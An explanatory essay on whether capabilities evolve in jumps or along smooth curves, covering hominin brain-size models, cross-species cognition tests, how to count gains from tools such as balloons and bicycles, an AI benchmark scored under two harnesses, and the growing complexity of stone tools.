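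In *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis in the evolution of fossil lineages* (2007), the palaeontologist Gene Hunt compared three models of how a trait, such as shell length, changes from one layer of fossils to the next. The models were a random walk whose steps average zero; directional change, which is the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs; and stasis, in which the trait scatters around a fixed level. Hunt fitted them to more than 250 series of fossil measurements and scored each fit with a penalty for extra coefficients, much as BIC does. Directional change fit best in only 5% of the series, and the other 95% were split about equally between random walks and stasis. A sustained increase in a hominin species' brain size would thus be unusual, which is a reason to demand good evidence for it.

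Whether a series looks directional depends partly on how finely one divides time. Suppose the average step is 1 unit and steps typically vary by 5. Over one step, the random variation is five times the trend. Over a hundred steps, the trend adds up to 100 units but the random variation to only about 50, because random steps partly cancel. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) argues that, in human evolution, a weak but persistent push looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones.

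Sparse fossils make these models hard to fit. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic measurement errors, the estimated variance of the steps often comes out negative, which is impossible, so analysts have to set it to zero. The fitted model can then overstate or understate the direction of change. Uneven rock layers also leave samples unevenly spaced in time. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* simulated carbonate rocks in which neighbouring samples can be less than a thousand years apart, or more than half a million. If analysts assume the spacing is equal, a smooth trend that crosses a long gap in the rock will look like a jump.

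### What the skulls show

*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) used methods developed by Hunt to compare six models of how hominin brain size changed between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. The sample had 94 specimens from 13 species, according to George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years*. The researchers averaged brain volumes over periods of 200,000 years. The models were a random walk, steady growth, stasis, and three in which an initial stasis is followed by stasis at a new level, a random walk or growth. A shift from one level of stasis to another would be a jump. Steady growth fitted by far the best, and every period's average lay within the range it predicted. However, with only about fourteen periods, the comparison could easily miss a small jump. It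 also ends just as hominin brains begin to overlap with modern ones in size, so it cannot rule out a later jump.

The average brain size across all hominins can rise even if no species' brain grows. Suppose two species have brains of 500 and 700 cubic centimetres. If the first dies out and the second grows to 720, the average rises from 600 to 720, but only 20 of those 120 cubic centimetres come from growth. Du and colleagues divided the hominin trend in this way and attributed 88% of it to growth within lineages when they recognised few species, and 64% when they recognised many. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species and the loss of smaller-brained ones such as *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed genus that left no descendants.

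Du and colleagues also doubt that growth within lineages was steady. They used published estimates of how strongly natural selection acts and how readily brain size responds to calculate that constant selection would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. Brains grew more slowly than this in all but one of the intervals they studied. They infer that episodes of selection alternated with periods of no change or random drift, all too brief to show in the fossil record. If so, the gradual trend they found consists of many small bursts. The inference is uncertain, because halving the assumed strength of selection would make constant growth match the observed average, although they consider selection that weak hard to distinguish from none.

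Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied 285 skulls going back about seven million years, accounting for body size and evolutionary relationships. They ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data and family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and species labels. For each skull, they separated the average date of its species from how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. Later individuals had larger brains than earlier members of their own species. Species with larger bodies also had larger brains, but once the model included body size, a species' average date had no clear effect. The number of branchings in its ancestry also had no clear effect, although punctuated equilibrium predicts one. Brain size increased faster within species in more recent lineages, so the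 overall increase accelerated smoothly.

The result held when Püschel and colleagues merged or reclassified the doubtful species. This check matters because lumping a small-brained species together with its larger-brained successor would make a step between the two look like growth within one species. Body size is a weaker point, because 184 of the skulls had no body weight of their own and the researchers mostly drew one at random from the range for the species. Random draws would hide most of any link between body size and brain size within a species, though living primates show little such link either.

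A jump in body size could also have caused a jump in brain size. *Why Human Body Size Leaped 2 Million Years Ago* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports a new analysis which found that body weight rose steadily in early hominins and then jumped within the genus *Homo*. If brains kept pace with bodies across species, as Püschel and colleagues' model implies, brain volume could have jumped without any jump relative to body size.

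Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012) make the case for steps in *Hominin cognitive evolution*. They report sudden increases in brain size at about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, along with gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. In Africa the brains of *Homo* grew gradually, while in Eurasia steps at about 400,000 and 100,000 years ago coincide with migrations. Such steps don't require sudden evolution, because newcomers may have brought larger brains that had grown gradually elsewhere, much as aeroplanes had improved for years before they entered the record for crossing the Atlantic. Shultz and colleagues found no match between periods of rapid growth and changes in climate.

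Gingerich's analysis helps explain why such studies disagree. He combined 14 earlier datasets into one of 233 specimens, left out *Paranthropus* and similar side branches, and averaged brain size over periods of 100,000 years. He found little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 0.7 million, and growth again until near the present. Diniz Filho (2019) likewise cites earlier work that found some stasis in relative brain size between 1.5 and 0.5 million years ago. When Gingerich changed the length of the averaging periods, the same four phases appeared but their character changed.

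| Length of period averaged | First phase | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | stasis | random | stasis | random |
| 100,000 years | stasis | directional | stasis | directional |
| 200,000 years | random | directional | random | directional |

The series looks more static when time is divided more finely and more directional when it is divided more coarsely, as we would expect from the example with random steps. Gingerich prefers periods of 100,000 years because that roughly matches the precision of the dates. However, his test for the phases is probably too lenient. It compares every pair of periods, so 28 averages yield 378 rates of change, and it resamples these as if they were independent. He also tested about 300 overlapping stretches of the series, which raises the risk of false positives. Even if all four phases are real, they are a succession of kinks,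 with growth spread over hundreds of thousands of years.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared four models of how hominin brain size evolved relative to what body size would predict. The best-scoring model combined a trend towards larger brains with acceleration. The scores imply relative weights of about 65% for that model, 31% for acceleration without a consistent direction, and 4% for the two models without acceleration combined. The evidence for acceleration is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for a consistent trend towards larger brains.

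None of these analyses finds a leap from ape-sized to human-sized brains. They differ on whether brains grew continuously or in a few pulses, and there are too few fossils to settle the question. Brain size could have jumped by a few per cent at almost any time without leaving a clear trace.

### Comparing the brains of living species

Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers usually correct for body size. Schoenemann (2013) describes the encephalization quotient as probably the most widely used correction. In the form that the psychologist Harry Jerison gave it for mammals, with both masses in grams, it is

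EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A person of 65 kilograms with a brain of 1,350 grams scores about 7, and a chimpanzee of 45 kilograms with a brain of 390 grams scores about 2.6. But a capuchin monkey of 3 kilograms with a brain of 70 grams scores 2.8, and a gorilla scores only about 1.7. Few primatologists would rank the intelligence of these animals in the order of their scores.

The correction also depends on the assumed curve. A power of two thirds gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) examined 4,679 species in seven classes of animals and found that the line bends almost everywhere. A species' brain can therefore seem unusually large or small simply because it was compared with a straight line.

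Related species are also not independent data points, as Joseph Felsenstein explained in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). Suppose 20 monkey species inherited large brains and complex social groups from one ancestor, and 20 lemur species inherited small brains and simple groups from another. A graph of all 40 would show a strong correlation, but the two traits may have changed together only once. To solve this, Felsenstein compared neighbouring branches of the family tree. He divided each difference by the square root of the total time the two branches have had to diverge, because typical differences in a random walk grow with the square root of time.

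Rough figures for apes illustrate this correction. The logarithms of human and chimpanzee brain volumes differ by 1.24, and the two branches have evolved separately for a combined 14 million years or so, which makes the adjusted difference 0.33. For chimpanzees and gorillas, whose lineages split perhaps nine million years ago, the adjusted difference is about 0.06. The human branch therefore contains far more change than we would expect from the time alone. But the calculation covers the whole branch at once, so it would give the same result whether the change came in one leap or many small steps.

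By neuron count, the human brain is a large primate brain with no special density of neurons. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (2009), Azevedo, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. They used Herculano-Houzel's method, which breaks brain tissue down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stains those from neurons, and estimates the total from samples. The trend across other primates predicts about 93 billion neurons for a brain of that size. A rodent brain of the same mass would have only about 12 billion, because neurons are larger and sparser in rodent species with bigger brains.

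This finding is compatible with the evidence that human brain evolution was exceptional, because the two concern different metrics. Humans have about as many neurons as expected for their brain size, but a far larger brain than expected for their body size. *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind* describes phylogenetic work that places shifts towards larger brains at the origin of the hominins and again when humans and Neanderthals diverged from other hominins. Although humans fit a scaling rule for neurons across living species, their ancestors may not have moved along that trend at a steady pace.

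A trend fitted to apes gives a plausible prediction of human group size from the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and researchers have used the same trend to estimate group sizes for extinct hominins (Stout, 2018). Those estimates rise smoothly because the method puts every species on the same line, so they are not further evidence of continuity.

### Children and apes on the same tests

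In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding communicative gestures.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
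|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, share correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, share correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |

If human intelligence were more of a single general ability, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues argue instead that humans develop special social skills early, which let children learn from those around them and so take part in cumulative culture. Human adults would beat apes on many physical tasks, but they have had years of teaching.

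Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because children dealt with members of their own species, while apes dealt with humans. Humans also ran the physical tasks, on which chimpanzees did as well as children, so general unease with the experimenters cannot explain the whole gap. That unease could still matter more when the task is to read or copy the experimenter. The size of the gap also depends on the mix of tasks, since a battery with less copying and more gaze-following would give a different average.

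### A difference in kind?

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that humans and the higher animals differ mentally in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli dispute this in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that animals learn a great deal from perception and can respond to simple relations, but argue that only humans reason about relations separately from the appearance of the things related. For example, a person can see that a roof is to a house as a lid is to a pot, or explain someone's action by a belief nobody can observe.

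Much of their case consists of simpler explanations for animals' successes. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical pictures from one of 16 different pictures, which looks like an understanding of "same" and "different". But their performance drops sharply when the displays contain only a few pictures, even though two are enough for someone who understands sameness. An animal that responds to how varied the display looks would fail in this way, because two different pictures are not much more varied than two identical ones.

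Later experiments have narrowed the divide without closing it. *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* (Fagot and Thompson, 2011) reports that six of 29 baboons learned, after many thousands of trials, to match an identical pair of shapes with another identical pair, even when the two pairs had no shape in common. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016), apes watched films of a person searching for an object that had moved without the person seeing. The apes tended to look first towards the place where the person would wrongly expect to find it. Those who think human and animal minds differ in kind can reply that the apes had learned a rule about where people search, and that an ability that takes a baboon months to acquire is not the one children use every day.

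A large difference in results can also arise without a new mechanism. If solving an analogy requires holding several relations in mind at once, a gradual improvement in memory could turn near-constant failure into regular success, as in the 30-step task described earlier. Tests on living species would then show a sharp divide, even though each generation had differed only slightly from its parents.

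Penn and colleagues' argument could therefore be right without settling whether there was a jump. A difference in kind might have arisen in a single lineage over a thousand generations or a hundred thousand, and researchers cannot test the extinct hominins that could have shown which.

### What brain volume leaves out

The history of brain volume may not reveal a jump in intelligence, because intelligence doesn't seem to depend on volume alone. Hominins with similar brain volumes, such as Neanderthals and modern humans, could differ widely in what they did, and some with small brains did surprisingly complex things. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated stone tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene*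 (2025) argues that *Homo naledi*, with a brain of at most about 610 cubic centimetres, treated its dead in deliberate and shared ways, though other researchers dispute the evidence. Bernard Wood, one of Du's co-authors, sees "no clear link between brain size and behavior".

Brain size is also only weakly linked to intelligence among living people. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in a meta-analysis of 88 studies, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Average brain size has fallen slightly since the end of the last ice age, according to Gingerich, even though people invented farming, writing and science in that time.

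Growth in brain volume, even in a burst, may not reflect selection for intelligence either. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand without direct selection for brain size, because their growth is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles. This mechanism could explain how hominin brains grew, but it has not been established.

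Ability could also have jumped without a change in skull volume. *The mystery of language evolution* argues that signs of symbolic behaviour appear only well after the first anatomically modern humans, and that the steady innovation typical of people with language came very late. A reorganisation of the brain at that stage might have caused such a jump. But the oldest surviving symbol gives only the latest possible date for when the ability behind it arose, since people could have talked for many thousands of years before anyone made an engraving that survived.

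## How should gains from tools be counted?

Since the last ice age, people have gone from throwing spears to sending probes out of the Solar System. This is an enormous increase in how far they can send an object, though measurements of their brains show no progress over the same period. Comparing species, or people with machines, therefore requires first deciding how much of their equipment to include.

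An unaided count includes only the body and brain. A self-made count adds the tools that one individual can make from raw materials, using whatever it has learned. A population count includes everything that members of a species have built and handed down. For humans, that means cumulative culture, the skills and tools that build up over generations of social learning and that no individual would invent alone.

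The self-made count is the hardest to apply because it depends on how much the maker may learn from others. New Caledonian crows, which use twigs and leaves to pull insects out of holes, make simple tools even when hand-raised with no other crow to copy. Few people who grew up alone would invent a bow, so allowing learned skills raises the count for humans much more than for crows.

### How high can a human go?

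In 1973 an airliner over Ivory Coast hit a Rüppell's vulture at about 11,300 metres, the highest bird flight on record. The best comparable figure for a human without tools is probably the 2.45 metres that Javier Sotomayor cleared in the high jump in 1993, so humans are unremarkable land animals by this measure if gains from tools are excluded.

Self-made tools help only a little. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) puts a good rock throw at around 25 metres. An arrow that leaves a wooden bow at 50 metres per second can rise at most about 130 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the acceleration of gravity), and the archer, like the rock thrower, stays on the ground.

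Even on the population count, humans took a long time to pass the vulture. Balloons reached 4,000 metres in 1784 and 7,280 metres in 1803. In 1918 the shells of the Paris Gun rose to 42,300 metres, nearly four times the vulture's height, and in 1944 a V-2 rocket reached 174,600 metres. Neither the shells nor the rocket carried anyone. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) tracks only people, so its record soon falls below one that includes unmanned objects.

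| Date | Highest person so far | Highest object so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1803 | 7,280 m | 7,280 m |
| 1923 | 11 km | 42 km |
| 1957 | between 24 and 51 km | 864,000 km |
| 1961 | 327 km | about 300 million km |

The last two figures for objects are rough estimates for the pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957. The person in 1961 is Yuri Gagarin.

Whether a projectile counts as a human capability depends on the comparison. The vulture carried its own body to 11,300 metres, so the matching human record is the greatest height a person has reached, which passed the vulture's only after 1923. If the question is how high a species can send an object, shells and rockets count, as do the stones that chimpanzees throw. Both comparisons are fair, but comparing the Paris Gun's shell with the vulture's flight is not, because it measures an object for one species and a body for the other.

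Smaller choices also affect the result. AI Impacts measures objects from the launch site, which excludes mountaineering, but measures people from sea level, which includes it. Inca climbers had reached a summit at 6,739 metres by about 1500, so the balloon of 1784 set a record for objects well below a height that people had already reached on foot. The balloon of 1803 beat the earlier balloon by 82% but the Inca climbers by only 8%. The researchers also exclude objects tied to birds, because a ring on a vulture's leg could otherwise have beaten the early balloons. They include debris that a gunpowder explosion unintentionally launched in 1280, to a height they estimate at 2.5 kilometres.

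The record for objects contains six jumps of more than ten years, and the record for people contains only one. Part of the difference arises because the researchers chose to treat the trend for people as exponential throughout. They also didn't assess the 1803 balloon as a jump for people, since nobody knows how Inca climbing records developed.

Sometimes the counting rule makes no difference for centuries and then suddenly matters. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, weapons could cross the Atlantic no faster than a piloted vehicle until the late 1950s, so measuring either passengers or weapons would have produced the same trend line. The first intercontinental missile raised the speed for weapons to about 10,000 knots, while passengers still travelled by aeroplane.

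### The energy cost of a kilometre

Humans also change rank when the metric is the energy needed to travel. Schmidt-Nielsen (1972), a physiologist, compared swimming, flying and running animals by

energy cost = metabolic rate ÷ speed

Dividing an animal's metabolic rate, in calories per gram of body weight per hour, by its speed, in kilometres per hour, gives the calories needed to move one gram of the animal one kilometre.

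In *Bicycle Technology*, the engineer Wilson (1973) charted the energy that animals and machines use to move each gram of their weight one kilometre, based mostly on data from the zoologist Vance Tucker. A walking person uses about 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre, more than a horse, a salmon or a jet airliner. A cyclist uses about 0.15 and travels three or four times as fast. Wilson ranked the cyclist first among all moving creatures and machines.

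A bicycle has no energy source of its own. It saves energy because the rider sits, so the leg muscles don't have to hold the body up. The rider also doesn't have to lift and lower the body at every step, as a walker does, or lose energy each time a foot hits the ground.

The cyclist's first place in Wilson's ranking depends on which animals are included. Schmidt-Nielsen estimated that a 90-kilogram dolphin cruising at 10 knots would use 2 calories per gram per hour if water flowed smoothly over its skin. Ten knots is 18.5 kilometres per hour, so the dolphin would use about 0.11 calories per gram per kilometre, less than the cyclist. With turbulent flow at 20 knots, he estimated about 0.5. Nobody had yet measured a swimming dolphin's oxygen use, so it remained uncertain whether the dolphin or the cyclist used less energy.

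Body size matters too, because larger animals generally use less energy per gram. A human swimmer uses about 30 times as much energy as expected for a fish of the same weight. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler*, a 2025 update of Wilson's chart, claims only that cyclists are among the most efficient travellers on land. The cyclist falls roughly on the line for swimmers, so the bicycle raises a mediocre land animal to about the efficiency of a fish its size. That is a large gain, but less exceptional than ranking first overall.

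Gains from the bicycle belong in the population count, because no rider could make all its parts from ore and rubber. Wilson estimates that a bicycle has well over 1,000 parts, nearly half of them in the chain. The Scottish blacksmith Kirkpatrick Macmillan came closer to qualifying for the self-made count in 1839, when he built a treadle-driven two-wheeler for his own use, though he presumably didn't smelt the iron.

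None of these figures includes the energy needed to make the bicycle. For a rider of 70 kilograms, the saving of 0.60 calories per gram comes to 42 kilocalories per kilometre. Over 20,000 kilometres that is 840,000 kilocalories, roughly the energy in 100 litres of petrol. If building and maintaining the bicycle took more than this, walking would use less energy overall. But Wilson also left out the food a horse needs to grow its body, so a comparison that includes the energy used to make the bicycle should include that food too. Besides the rider's energy, *Energy And Equity* (Illich, 1978) considered how many hours people had to work to buy a bicycle or a car.

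### Do tools belong to the organism?

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins gave one argument for counting tools. An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help produce, such as the shape of its teeth. Dawkins argued that genes also have effects outside the body, and that natural selection acts on these in the same way. Laland and Sterelny (2006) explain that standard evolutionary theory treats a beaver's dam like any other part of the beaver's phenotype. Genes that led to dam-building spread because they did better than the alternatives.

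The concept of the extended phenotype gives good reason to credit beavers with their dams, but little reason to credit humans with bicycles. An artefact is part of the extended phenotype only if genetic differences between builders produce differences in what they build. Dawkins applied this test in a 2004 reply to critics, where he denied that a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype. Architects design different buildings mainly because they have different training, clients and materials. Crows' hooked tools are an intermediate case. Crows raised alone still make tools, which suggests an inherited tendency, but the shapes of wild crows' tools vary between regions in ways that may reflect learning.

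In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory and should count as part of his mind, provided that he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there.

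Those conditions support counting a person's own reliable equipment, but not everything humanity has made. A library in another city would not meet them. The argument also concerns thinking, so it has little bearing on whether a dam or a hook belongs to an animal's body. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse using something with being made of it. Otto's thinking depends on his pen as well as his notebook, but few people would call the pen part of his mind.

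The engineer Adrian Bejan goes furthest, writing in *Evolution as Physics* (2016) that humans and technology are "one species, not two". His "human and machine species" includes shirts, harvested food and power from an animal or an electrical socket. He recalls a conference speaker who said that natural systems improve over time, whereas a human-made device is lifeless and fixed. Bejan replies that the device is like an animal's toenails, and that the whole animal corresponds to people together with everything they use. On this view, devices improve as people replace them.

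His main evidence comes from aircraft. Bejan, Charles and Lorente (2014), in *The evolution of airplanes*, plotted speed against body mass for insects, birds and aircraft on one graph. Speed rises roughly with the sixth root of mass, so a flier 64 times as heavy goes about twice as fast. Bigger aircraft also have bigger engines, much as bigger animals have bigger muscles. This match is looser, because the fitted formula implies that engines make up about 9% of a 10-ton aircraft but less than 5% of a 400-ton one. Bejan and colleagues also acknowledge that aircraft don't flap their wings and have separate parts for thrust and lift, whereas a bird's wings provide both.

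Basic physics explains most of the speed curve. To stay up, a flier needs lift equal to its weight, and lift is proportional to wing area times speed squared. Among fliers of the same shape and density, wing area grows as mass to the power of two thirds. Therefore

speed² ∝ mass ÷ mass^(2/3) = mass^(1/3), so speed ∝ mass^(1/6)

This derivation doesn't depend on who built the flier or how it evolved, so it applies to a toy glider too. The shared curve shows that birds and aircraft face the same physical constraints, but not that an aircraft is part of the human species.

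### Tools with a trend of their own

A strong reason to treat tools separately is that they can improve without any change in the people who use them. About seven generations passed between the balloon of 1784 and the pellets of 1957. At the average rate in the fossil record, human brains would have grown by about 42 cubic millimetres in that time, the volume of a peppercorn, while the record for height rose more than 200,000-fold. If a graph attributes this rise to "humans" without qualification, readers may look for its cause in human biology.

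Tools can also serve a species that had no part in making them. In November 1957 the Soviet Union put a dog, Laika, into an orbit that reached about 1,660 kilometres, higher than any person went before 1968. In September 1968 two tortoises flew around the Moon, three months before the first astronauts did. Both flights reflect human capability, so a population count has to credit tools to the species that made them, even when another species is on board.

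Bejan's definition is hard to reconcile with this requirement. If the power that people draw from a horse belongs to the human and machine species, then a horse's speed counts for humans as well as for horses. The same difficulty arises with Betty, a captive crow. In experiments reported in 2002, she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. She made the hook from wire that only people could have made. The self-made count, which starts from raw materials, would therefore exclude the hook, even though the researchers were interested in the bending.

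Removing all tools from the count means measuring some animals in conditions in which they rarely live. Few people could survive a northern winter without clothing or fire, and a beaver without a pond is easy prey. Laland and Sterelny also contrast the standard view of the dam with niche construction, which emphasises that organisms change the environment in which they and their descendants evolve. For example, a pond favours beavers that swim well. If tools helped to shape the body in this way, even the unaided count includes some of their effects.

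A population count can include both inherited objects and inherited designs. The longest known beaver dam, in Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park, is about 800 metres long, and several generations probably worked on it. Later beavers inherited the wood and mud already in place but, as far as anyone knows, not a better design. Humans inherit both objects and designs, and a design can keep improving after every object made from it has worn out. Researchers can therefore study the history of tools separately from the history of bodies, even if the two have influenced each other.

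### One AI model, two scores

Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs inside a harness, the software that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps. On the day Astra launched in September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

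The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

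| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

It isn't obvious which harness is fairer to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra was like Otto, because it lost any earlier reasoning it hadn't written down. The human testers had no scratch pad but kept their memories between moves, and in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test. But ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it values that harness for treating all companies alike.

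ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Because Astra wrote these programs itself, the result is close to a self-made count. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

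The cost of a human player depends even more on what is included. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If we count only the energy the brain uses, priced as household electricity, the cost is less than a tenth of a cent. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000.

### A rule for fair comparison

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, used the 99.9% score. Many reports then set it beside the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in a technology publication that had made the same comparison itself, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain has two parts:

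99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

Only 54.9 points of the gain come from comparing the two models under the same conditions. The other 37.2, or 40% of the total, come from changing the harness. Any series that changes how it counts gains from tools will show a similar jump. Even if nothing improves on the date of the switch, the graph rises by however much the extra tools added to the score on that date.

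To compare fairly, an analyst should therefore decide what to include and apply that choice to every point. If Astra keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, Sol should have an equivalent feature. Thrown stones should count for chimpanzees if shells count for humans. The choice should also cover the resources a tool requires, so an analyst who includes the energy for building a bicycle should treat the other travellers the same way.

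Subtracting the contribution of tools doesn't leave a single figure for the organism or model, because that contribution depends on the user. In the table of Astra's scores, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Scores near 100% also leave little room for a difference between effort levels to show. The benefit of a bicycle likewise depends on the species using it. It is therefore better to report results with and without the tool, as ARC Prize now plans to do for its two harnesses.

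Two complete series can also show the cause of a change of pace. If performance improves faster with the tools but not without them, the likely cause is better tools or better use of them. If both series change pace at the same date, the body or the model itself may have changed. For humans, the unaided series is seldom that detailed, because skulls and skeletons are poor evidence of what people could do from one century to the next. Far more tools than skeletons have survived, so the longest detailed records of human capability almost all use the population count.

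## Has human technology sped up in steps or along one curve?

Stone tools are the longest record of the technological abilities of humans and their ancestors. They survive almost anywhere, and nearly all of them were made in the same basic way, by striking flakes off a larger stone called a core. Archaeologists can therefore compare a tool made three million years ago with one made in the nineteenth century.

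### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, asked when toolmaking became too complex for anyone to work out alone. They used 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to The Debrief's *600000 years ago a transfer of ancient knowledge*. Paige's earlier dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), explains the method, which uses a list of 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone so that it flakes better, switching to a softer hammer, or preparing the edge where the next blow will land. Each step counts once, however often the maker repeated it, so the total measures the variety of know-how rather than the amount of work.

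The baselines show what toolmakers can do without cumulative culture. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo take five steps to make a brush-tipped probe for catching termites, and a sixth to restore a worn tip. Cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil takes only two. In *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, Moore and Perston (2016) struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a core, with no plan for its final shape. Some of the results resembled handaxes and other tools that archaeologists had taken as signs of planning. The longest sequence had five steps by Paige's count. Paige's published study also used experiments with people who had never made stone tools.

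| | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baselines | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The ranges come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

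That date marks when complexity crossed a threshold, which would happen eventually even if complexity rose smoothly. The date also depends on how one applies the threshold. In his dissertation, Paige put the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago, because a seven-step sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda was one step longer than the chimpanzees' six. The later study used the point when the tools became significantly more complex than the baselines, which moved the date by more than a million years.

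Paige also tested for a change in pace. He noted each new maximum in the number of steps, divided the past into periods of 100,000 years, and estimated when new steps began to accumulate faster, assuming this happened exactly once. The most likely dates ran from 740,000 to 40,000 years ago. When he simulated errors in the dates and step counts, the range stretched back to 2.7 million years ago. When he also removed most of the younger sites, to make them as sparse as the older ones, the range covered almost the whole record.

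The younger sites matter so much because Paige had only 12 sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, and the record tends to be higher when there are more candidates, as with AI models. The median number of steps is less sensitive to the number of sites, and it doubled from 5 before that date to 10 between then and the end of the last ice age. Toolmaking therefore probably became more complex, but the tools don't show whether the increase sped up at a particular time.

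Other researchers disagree about when toolmakers began to need one another's knowledge. *Archaeology and the origins of human cumulative culture* (2019) compares three sites at Gona, Ethiopia, from 2.6 million years ago. Toolmaking methods differed between the sites in ways that the local stone could not explain, which suggests that toolmakers copied the methods of those around them. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* replies that individuals could have reinvented such simple techniques, even if seeing others use tools made them more likely to try. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that cumulative culture might have begun earlier than 600,000 years ago, with ropes, nets or wooden structures that have since rotted away.

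### A revolution or a gap in the record?

The archaeological record in Europe changes abruptly between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, as modern humans replaced Neanderthals. New kinds of blades, bone tools, ornaments and cave art appear within a few thousand years. Some archaeologists called this the "human revolution". Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago gave people a fully modern capacity for language and invention.

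Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that their colleagues had mistaken the history of Europe for the history of the species. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange appear at least tens of thousands of years earlier, in different places and at different times. On this view, people in Africa developed these tools and practices gradually and later carried them to Europe, where their arrival looks like a single event.

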